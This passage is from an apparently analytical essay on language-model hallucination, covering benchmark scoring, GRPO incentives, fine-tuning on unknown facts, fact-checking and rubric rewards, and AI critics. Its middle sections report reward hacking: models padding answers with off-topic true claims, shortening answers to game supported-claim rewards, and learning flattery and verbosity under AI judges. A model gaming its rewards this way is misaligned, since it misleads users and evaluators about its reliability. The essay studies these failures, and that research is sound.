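The theory fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. It explains invented references less well, because models have often made up titles even though published works tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store a catalogue. They also cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, facts that appear only once, and calibration.

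*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, does not distinguish true statements from false ones. It counts any statement that the source of the documents could contain as a "fact", so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it writes something absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a model that repeats the 24-hour rule from the web isn't hallucinating. The later version assumes that all the training text is true, with the caveat that errors in real text should lead to more model errors.

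Human feedback helps most with popular misconceptions. According to the 2025 paper, later training reduces them, which fits InstructGPT's higher score on TruthfulQA. Raters can correct a misconception because many people repeat it and someone has usually debunked it, but they can't check every rarely mentioned fact, such as a birthday that appeared once in an obituary.

### What a guess is worth

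Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so the best strategy for getting the highest score is to answer every question.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and say so in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2, which is a mistake. Its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A guess at 30% confidence is then worth

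$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

compared with +0.3 under right-or-wrong scoring. The expected score of an answer changes with the penalty as follows, while "I don't know" always scores 0:

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Error costs 1 (threshold 50%) | Error costs 3 (threshold 75%) | Error costs 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
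| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade chats out of 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to responses that don't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 to fair responses that contain factual errors.

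### When the score becomes a training reward

The same arithmetic applies to training, so even a perfectly accurate answer key can lead a model to guess more. Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times under GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the rest of its group. It abstains 15 times and guesses once. If the guess matches the key, it scores 1 and the abstentions score 0, so GRPO strongly reinforces the guess, with an advantage of +3.9. If the guess is wrong, all 16 attempts score 0 and nothing changes. Training on this key can therefore make guessing more likely, but never less likely.

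A penalty for errors corrects this, but not always at the confidence threshold the developer chose. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so a lone wrong guess among abstentions scores −3.9 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. In such groups, training favors guessing whenever the guess is right more than half the time, even if the developer wanted the model to guess only when it was at least 75% or 90% likely to be right.

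A model can also fail by abstaining too often. If all 16 attempts abstain, the rewards are identical and the model gets no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies this kind of collapse in training with error penalties. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of that reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

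### A test on four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores discourage a working remedy, a simple consistency check. They ran four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from two scores in the paper.

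| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check cut errors by a third in Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds in the other three models. It also lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for every model. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved the score at every penalty they tried. At zero penalty, they told the models never to abstain and used the second answer to help choose the better one.

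The experiment also exposed a weakness in the proposal. To decide when to guess under the scoring rule, a model has to estimate how likely it is to be right, and the four models tested were badly overconfident. Even when abstaining earned 75% or 90% credit, which is equivalent to deducting 3 or 9 points for an error, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale without the check, worse than if they had never answered.

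The researchers also compared o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini under two sets of instructions. With no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest, while o4-mini got 76.8% wrong. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, nearly the same as o4-mini.

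GPT-5-mini could therefore answer about as many questions correctly as the older model, and it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on only about 9% of the extra questions it answered under the new instruction, compared with 43% of those it had answered before.

### Objections to the explanation

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations, but argues that they would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. Varying the threshold with the stakes would partly answer this objection, because a model could still guess when a mistake matters little. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of a made-up acronym, which does little harm, and a wrong weight limit for a lift, which could do a great deal.

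They concede that real users rarely state a threshold. The model would have to infer the stakes, and a test that states the penalty doesn't measure whether it can.

Another objection is that the theory gives two causes of hallucination without separating them. A model may lack the fact, or training may have rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point and designs an experiment that compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each differs. The distinction matters for feedback because a developer can change the incentive by changing the reward, but must supply missing facts some other way.

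The GPT-5-mini result suggests that both causes operate together. The model lacked most of the answers under either instruction, and the incentive determined whether it abstained or gave a wrong answer.

Web search reduces hallucinations by supplying missing facts, but right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. Some facts can't be found, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it.

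The weakest part of the argument is the claim that leaderboards drive what developers do. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for test scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, and three of the four were at OpenAI when they wrote the first version. But their experiment shows only that accuracy scores would count against one remedy, not that any company has rejected a remedy for that reason.

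### Correct labels for facts the model does not know

Accurate labels can do more direct damage when they state facts that are new to the model. Suppose a rater correctly writes down the location of an obscure town, but the model didn't learn that fact in pretraining. Training on the answer teaches the model to state a location it has no basis for. Several researchers had suspected that this encourages hallucination, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

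The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, and short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took 17 answers for each set, 170 in all. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. Over a third of the facts in the dataset were unknown.

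They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of questions, all with answers taken from the database. In one comparison, each set contained a single category of fact:

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, training stopped early | Test accuracy after full training | Accuracy on facts the model had always got right, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
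| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After full training on unknown facts, the model got wrong almost half of the questions it had previously answered reliably. The test questions didn't overlap with the training questions, so the new labels had damaged knowledge they didn't cover. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm.

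The best training set consisted of facts the model had got right only some of the time. Labels on facts it always got right were less useful, presumably because the model had less to learn from them. The most useful label for a question therefore depends on the model as well as on the truth, so it can't be identified by checking the label alone.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the correct answers to questions the model didn't know with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown to the model, training on the original labels left it right on 43% of test questions and wrong on 57%. With the replacements, it was right on about 36%, wrong on 22%, and abstained on the rest. Deleting true information from the labels therefore removed 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with about seven right ones.

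### Later tests of the same effect

The 2024 study used one model, now several generations old. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it already knew. In the smallest model, accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

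They also found two ways to prevent most of the damage. One was to update only the model's attention layers, the parts that relate words in a text to one another. This preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. The other, called self-distillation, penalized the model for moving away from the answers of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss to about 2 points while the model still learned the new facts. Self-distillation resembles the drift penalty in RLHF, so developers who use such a penalty may already get some of the benefit.

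The two studies differ over why the damage occurs. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning to produce answers it had no basis for. If that were the whole explanation, all unknown facts should do about the same harm. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning them to real countries. Some had names resembling real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names.

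Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the facts used realistic names, and by no more than 4 points when they used codes. In a smaller test, names that mixed the two did an intermediate amount of harm. This suggests that new facts interfere with similar ones the model already knows. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also shifts its answers for places it represents in a similar way, so it may start placing Milan in Greece. The model is more likely to retain facts that it was confident about and that have little in common with the new ones.

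The experiment covered only questions about which country a place is in, so it doesn't rule out a learned habit of guessing as an additional cause. It does give developers a reason to check for damage to knowledge closely related to the new labels. Correct labels on obscure towns might do a good deal of harm to a model's knowledge of well-known towns but little to its knowledge of chemistry.

Ordinary fine-tuning data has a milder effect. Kaplan and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The rate at which a judge model preferred its answers rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but the trained model's accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, the preference rate rose to 52.3% and accuracy to 85.2%. The loss of accuracy was therefore avoidable, but a developer who measured only preference would have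 missed it.

### Whether gains carry over to other subjects

The 2024 study also contains some of the most direct evidence on premise 6. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 kinds of question, such as where a place is, and kept seven other kinds for testing. They then estimated how accuracy changed as the model learned more of its training set:

| Change in accuracy from learning a full training set | Kinds of question in training | Kinds left out |
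|---|---|---|
| Known facts | +7.3 points | +3.2 points |
| Unknown facts | −8.3 points | −3.0 points |

About 44% of the benefit and 36% of the harm carried over. This is encouraging for premise 6, but it means damage can spread too. The labels were facts the model had already learned, so the gain can't have come from new ones. More likely, training made the model better at producing what it had learned.

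But all 19 kinds of question came from the same database and had the same short form. Moving from questions about a town's location to questions about a company's founder is a small step compared with moving from medicine to law. The study also used imitation training on answers, so the percentages may not apply to training on comparisons or to reinforcement learning.

Few, if any, published studies have trained a model to be accurate or to abstain in one subject and then counted its errors in a distant one. A useful study would label the medical questions a model can't answer "I don't know", train the model on those labels, and then test it on law. It would need to report right answers as well as errors, because a model that declined more questions in every subject would make fewer errors in law even if it were no better at identifying which questions it would get wrong.

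Independent tests hint that reliability doesn't spread evenly across fields. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different laboratories led in different fields on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. If reliability were mainly a general habit, we would expect the same model to lead in most fields. Differences in the models' training data could also produce this pattern.

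### Wrong answers in place of avoidance

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, gave good reason to think that scaling and feedback had made models worse at admitting ignorance. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from several families. They looked at whether models fail on the questions people find hard, how often models avoid a question, and whether rewording a prompt changes the result.

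Early models often avoided answering. According to a summary of the study, *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, larger models trained more to follow instructions gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often. Human supervisors frequently overlooked these errors, even on difficult questions. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concluded that users trust the models too much to be relied on to correct the errors.

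The newer models had been scaled up and also trained with human feedback, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the change. After finishing the study, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. They describe these examples as anecdotal, and a collection of failures can't show how common they are.

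How often 2025 models abstain depends on the developer. Without the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of SimpleQA questions, Grok 4 on 4% and GPT-5 on 7%, matching the pattern Zhou and colleagues described. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about 33% and GPT-5-mini on 63%. All five were large and heavily trained by the original study's standards, so scaling and feedback don't inevitably remove avoidance.

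A company can also quickly change how often its models guess. On the current AA-Omniscience leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, one version of Gemini 4 is wrong on only 4% of the questions it doesn't get fully right, and therefore on at most 4% of all questions. Its net score is at most 64, so it gets at most about 65% right and declines or only partly answers at least 30%. AA-Omniscience is a different test from SimpleQA, but that probably doesn't explain such a large contrast with a model that almost never abstained.

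These figures cover only one of the study's concerns. They don't show whether people have become better at noticing the remaining errors, or whether current models still fail on questions people find easy.

### Error rates in late 2026

Leading models now make far fewer factual errors than they did at the start of the year. The table gives the models with the highest accuracy on three successive versions of the AA-Omniscience leaderboard during 2026. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score:

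| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The last row comes from a revised test that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the improvement may be larger than it looks. Between the two Claude models, the share of wrong answers halved while the share of abstentions and partial answers hardly changed, so Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors mainly because it gets more answers right.

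Its low error rate was therefore achieved differently from that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more but didn't get more answers right. Feedback can teach a model to abstain and help it use facts it has already learned. But a model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and a gain of 12 points in right answers could come from more text, a larger network or longer reasoning before each answer. Developers change all of these between versions, along with the labels, and none seems to have published a comparison in which only the human feedback differed.

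The score may reflect answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, and that the published scores included the older model's answers. The leaderboard entry for Fable 5.2 also lists a fallback, but not how often the model used it.

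The error rates developers report depend on how they measure them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Later that day, OpenAI changed the figure to 2% and lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of each model's performance. The correction cut Astra's reported rate by more than half, a larger proportional drop than most of the label-cleaning experiments achieved by retraining a model.

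## Feedback backed by tests, sources and written criteria

When people judge answers by overall impression, they accept many wrong ones, and a model trained on their approval learns to make a good impression. Developers have tried to avoid this by basing the reward on checks such as whether a published source supports each claim or whether an answer meets criteria written in advance. They also use AI models to point out faults to human raters, or to do the labelling instead.

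### Checking an answer claim by claim

Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a model, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated the job:

1. A model writes ten short biographies of the same person.
2. A second model splits each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
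3. A small model trained for fact-checking compares each claim with the person's Wikipedia article.
4. The share of claims that the article supports becomes the biography's score.
5. In each pair of biographies, the one with the higher score counts as preferred, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The researchers tested the method on 59 people who were not in the training set. A version of Llama-2 trained only to imitate made 12.2 correct claims and 5.2 incorrect ones per biography. After training on the fact-checked pairs, it made 17.1 correct claims and 2.0 incorrect ones. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with ordinary RLHF, made 19.0 correct claims and 6.4 incorrect ones. Since the training labels contained no facts about the 59 people, the model probably became better at stating facts it already knew and leaving out guesses. This is some of the better evidence for premise 6, although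 the test questions were very similar to the training questions.

The same kind of automatic checker supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the model might have learned to score well on the checker without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check biographies from an older model, Llama-1, against Wikipedia. These people found that training raised the share of correct claims from 58% to 85%. The automatic checker gave higher figures, 67% before training and 92% after, but showed a similar gain.

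In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training to follow instructions often made models state more falsehoods. They traced part of the problem to training on facts new to the model, the effect Gekhman and colleagues measured. To reduce these falsehoods, they took factual accuracy into account in both the imitation and preference stages.

### Scoring well by saying less

A reward based on the share of supported claims has a loophole, because an answer with one correct claim gets the same perfect score as an answer with fifty. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a second loophole, seen in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

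They designed a reward with three parts to close both loopholes:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $B$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the weights on detail and relevance.

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. The full answer makes 20 claims, 15 of them supported. The short answer makes only the five safest claims. The padded answer is the full answer followed by 30 true statements about a related subject.

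| Answer | Claims supported | Share supported | First part of the reward | With a detail bonus ($\lambda$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Short | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Padded | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.88 | 1.27 |

The short answer scores higher than the full one, even though it leaves out ten true claims. The detail bonus nearly eliminates the difference, but it raises the padded answer's score even more, though that answer still contains all five unsupported claims. *Baichuan-M3*, a 2026 report on a medical model, also warns that true statements of little value lower the measured hallucination rate without correcting the central mistakes.

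In the experiment itself, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six tests:

| Reward | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the starting model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Share supported | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share supported and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
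| Share supported and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Every version roughly halved the unsupported claims. But without the relevance term, the judge scored the answers lower than the starting model's, because the trained model had added true statements that didn't address the question. The researchers' relevance bonus of 0.1 was enough to keep answers on topic in the experiment, though it would not be enough to put the full answer ahead of the padded one in my example. The researchers did not have people check the results, citing a cost of about $4 per answer, so the figures depend on automatic graders.

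Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler rule. An answer earns a reward of 1 if a checking model finds nothing in it that contradicts retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the share of wrong claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A judge's ratings of the model's general chat answers also barely changed, whereas they fell sharply when the reward was the share of supported claims.

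An all-or-nothing rule still favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, and one with 20 has a 36% chance. When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained model began to write brief answers with little information. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar tendency to shorten long answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method meant to prevent this by also rewarding the model for covering more of its knowledge.

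A checker's accuracy is limited by its sources. A checker that finds official police advice will reject the myth that people must wait 24 hours to report a relative missing, but one that finds a forum post repeating the myth may accept it. If the rule punishes only contradictions, an invented detail passes when none of the retrieved pages mention the subject. Someone has to choose which sources to trust and whether to count a claim with no source as false or as unchecked.

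### Criteria written by physicians

Sources are less useful for questions such as what to tell someone with a sudden severe headache, because every statement in a reply can be true even if the reply omits the advice to call an ambulance. Written criteria, often called rubrics, deal with this by listing what a good answer to a particular question should and shouldn't contain.

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known example. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, marks it as met or not met. The answer's score is its total points divided by the highest total possible.

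Suppose the criteria for the headache question give 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking when the pain began and 5 for listing other warning signs, and subtract 10 for recommending an unsafe dose of a painkiller. An answer that does all four scores 10 out of a possible 20, or 50%. If it also invents a statistic about strokes, it loses no points unless a physician wrote a criterion for that. Points for good advice can also offset the penalty for dangerous advice. The Chinese test limits this offsetting by setting 30 criteria per case and giving no credit to answers that meet too few of them.

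OpenAI had physicians grade some of the same answers as GPT-4.1 to find out whether the model applies the criteria as physicians would. It measured agreement by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. A perfect match scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 or less. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries of medical information, repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 answers and got 0.707.

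These scores are modest, but physicians don't agree with one another much more. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, used a closely related measure on 52 of the original conversations. Its AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. For the Japanese version, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Breaking a judgment into small questions evidently doesn't remove the disagreement between experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) also notes that 94.1% of the graded cases had exactly two physicians, so most disagreements were ties, which makes it hard to say who is right.

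### Whether training on criteria reduces errors

Developers can use the same kind of score as a training reward. Paying physicians to write criteria for tens of thousands of questions is too expensive, so language models usually write them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model the question and a reference answer and asks it to write criteria in four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfalls.

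Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested whether this makes answers better in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions with AI-written criteria, and did the same for science. One language model graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked its grades.

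GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, often gave the model credit for criteria its answers didn't meet. Early in the medical training, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. By the end, it rejected 65%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

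But better grading did not make the answers more accurate. The panel preferred the model trained with the better grader on 85.8% of medical questions when it compared answers using the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

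Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria are the cause. About 90% of the points were for including something, and less than 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. The facts a good answer should mention are easy to list, but nobody can list every false statement a model might add. HealthBench gives the second kind of criterion more weight, 22.5%, but the trained model showed the same pattern on its questions. A higher HealthBench score therefore doesn't prove that a model makes fewer false statements.

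An obvious fix is to add a criterion saying that every claim must be correct. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried this, along with a criterion against padding. They also tried a different reward, which combines coverage of the criteria $C$ with precision $P$, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary:

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

An answer with 80% coverage but only 25% precision scores 0.38, while an answer with 60% of each scores 0.60, so the model can't make up for false or useless sentences by adding more content. The results on medical questions were:

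| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Length | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two extra criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two extra criteria made almost no difference, presumably because they were a small part of a long list. Checking every sentence worked much better. But the answers were still about 45% longer than the untrained model's, so they probably contained slightly more wrong or unnecessary text in total, even though it made up a smaller share of the answers. GPT-5.4 did the grading, and no physicians checked the answers.

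These two studies show that a list of desirable content is a poor safeguard against errors, even when it is applied accurately. Both studies used small models and AI-written criteria, so they don't show what a large developer could achieve with criteria from physicians.

### AI critics that help human raters

Another approach keeps the human rater but adds an AI critic, a model that points out possible faults in an answer. OpenAI researchers led by Nat McAleese tested this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

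False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones. If 30 answers in 100 are faulty, it raises 24 correct alarms and 7 false ones. If only 3 in 100 are faulty, it raises 2.4 correct alarms and 9.7 false ones, so four alarms in five are wrong. Raters will reject many good answers if they trust the critic, or miss the few real faults if they learn to ignore it. A critic is most useful when it gives evidence the rater can check, such as a test the program fails or a sentence from a source.

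AI tools may be part of the reason Skywork's annotators produced better labels, but the annotators got search engines at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Editing a draft against a source

Raters can also correct an answer instead of scoring it. A model drafts a reply from a document, a person checks it against the document and fixes it, and the corrected reply becomes training data. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to do this, to study how well it works. Each person edited eight replies to questions about topics like leave and health insurance. Four of the drafts were sound, and four gave plausible answers that the document did not support.

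The researchers graded the edited replies with six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. The average score was 5.77 when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it was not. They attribute the difference to the hallucinated drafts, but the drafts may have done less harm than that. People used the faulty draft in only 13% of cases. Even if all those replies had scored zero and the rest had scored as well as the replies with sound drafts, the average would have fallen by about 0.8 points instead of 1.4. The faulty drafts also answered different questions from the sound ones, and those questions may have been harder. For one of those questions, the right reply was that the assistant didn't know and the employee should ask a manager.

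Three methods meant to make people think first did not significantly reduce the drop in quality. People either wrote their own reply before seeing the draft, read the document first, or were shown highlighted passages that resembled the draft. One user complained that the highlighting nearly always missed the passage with the answer.

Some people kept the false draft and added the correct answer to it. One reply told an employee that of course they could use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking, then told them to book with a personal card. Training on that reply would teach the model both statements. Twelve of the 34 people used a faulty draft at least once, even though the instructions warned them that the AI might be wrong and they had the document in front of them.

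### Labels written by AI

AI-written labels cost far less than human ones, and a model doesn't get tired or rush. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists relying mainly on AI feedback as one proposed solution to unreliable raters, but says it is unclear how practical this is. The effect on accuracy depends a lot on what the developer asks the AI labeller to judge.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this by keeping the training method and changing the reward. When the reward was a language model's 0-to-10 score for overall quality, training raised the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. The all-or-nothing comparison with web pages had cut it to 37.5%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's quality score by only 0.1 points. Like the crowd workers in Hosking's study, the scoring model gave facts little weight when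 rating overall quality.

Asking directly about facts helps, but cheaper models are not very good at judging them. Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate graders with the majority verdict of three leading models on 40 medical answers. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.85 for judgments of which of two answers was better overall, but from 0.35 to 0.70 for judgments of whether a sentence was factually correct. The reference verdicts came from AI models too, so these figures would not reveal a false belief that all the models share.

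AI labellers share several human biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the tricks that models learn when an AI judge supplies the reward. This is unsurprising because many judges were trained on human preferences, and Jha found that three of them agreed more with crowd workers than with experts.

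A model can also label its own answers. In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question and had a model answer it 20 times. They used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the truth score, which required no outside source. In Llama-2's biographies, incorrect claims fell from 5.2 to 2.1, almost as much as with Wikipedia, though correct claims also fell slightly. In Llama-1's medical answers, incorrect claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9. The method works when a model's answers vary if it is guessing and stay the same otherwise. It fails on a popular myth, because a model that gives the 24-hour rule in 19 of 20 samples would score that claim at 0.95.

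*Features as Rewards* (2026) takes its feedback signal from inside the model, using probes to detect likely hallucinations. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model itself making fewer of them. The other 48 came from corrections and retractions the system added while answering.

### Where a check exists and where it doesn't

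The form of feedback a developer can use depends on what there is to compare an answer with:

| Task | What a grader can check against | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, computer programs | An answer key or tests | Whether the key and tests are right and complete |
| Biographies, company policies | Published sources or the document itself | Which sources to trust and which facts matter |
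| Medical advice | Sources for single claims, written criteria for the whole | What to include and how serious each omission is |
| Tone, promise of a research idea, degree of harm | Nothing independent of opinion | The verdict itself |

Many answers belong in more than one row. If someone asks what to do about a missing brother, a grader can check a claim about a waiting period for reporting him against police advice, but how much reassurance to offer is a matter of judgment. A single rating mixes the two, so a kind tone can make up for a false claim. Developers could prevent this by scoring the two separately and using preferences only to choose between answers that pass the factual check. This would also let them use scarce expert time on the parts that need judgment.

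For that part, developers can measure only how often graders agree. An AI grader that matched the physicians' 0.728 would predict one physician's opinion about as well as a second physician would.
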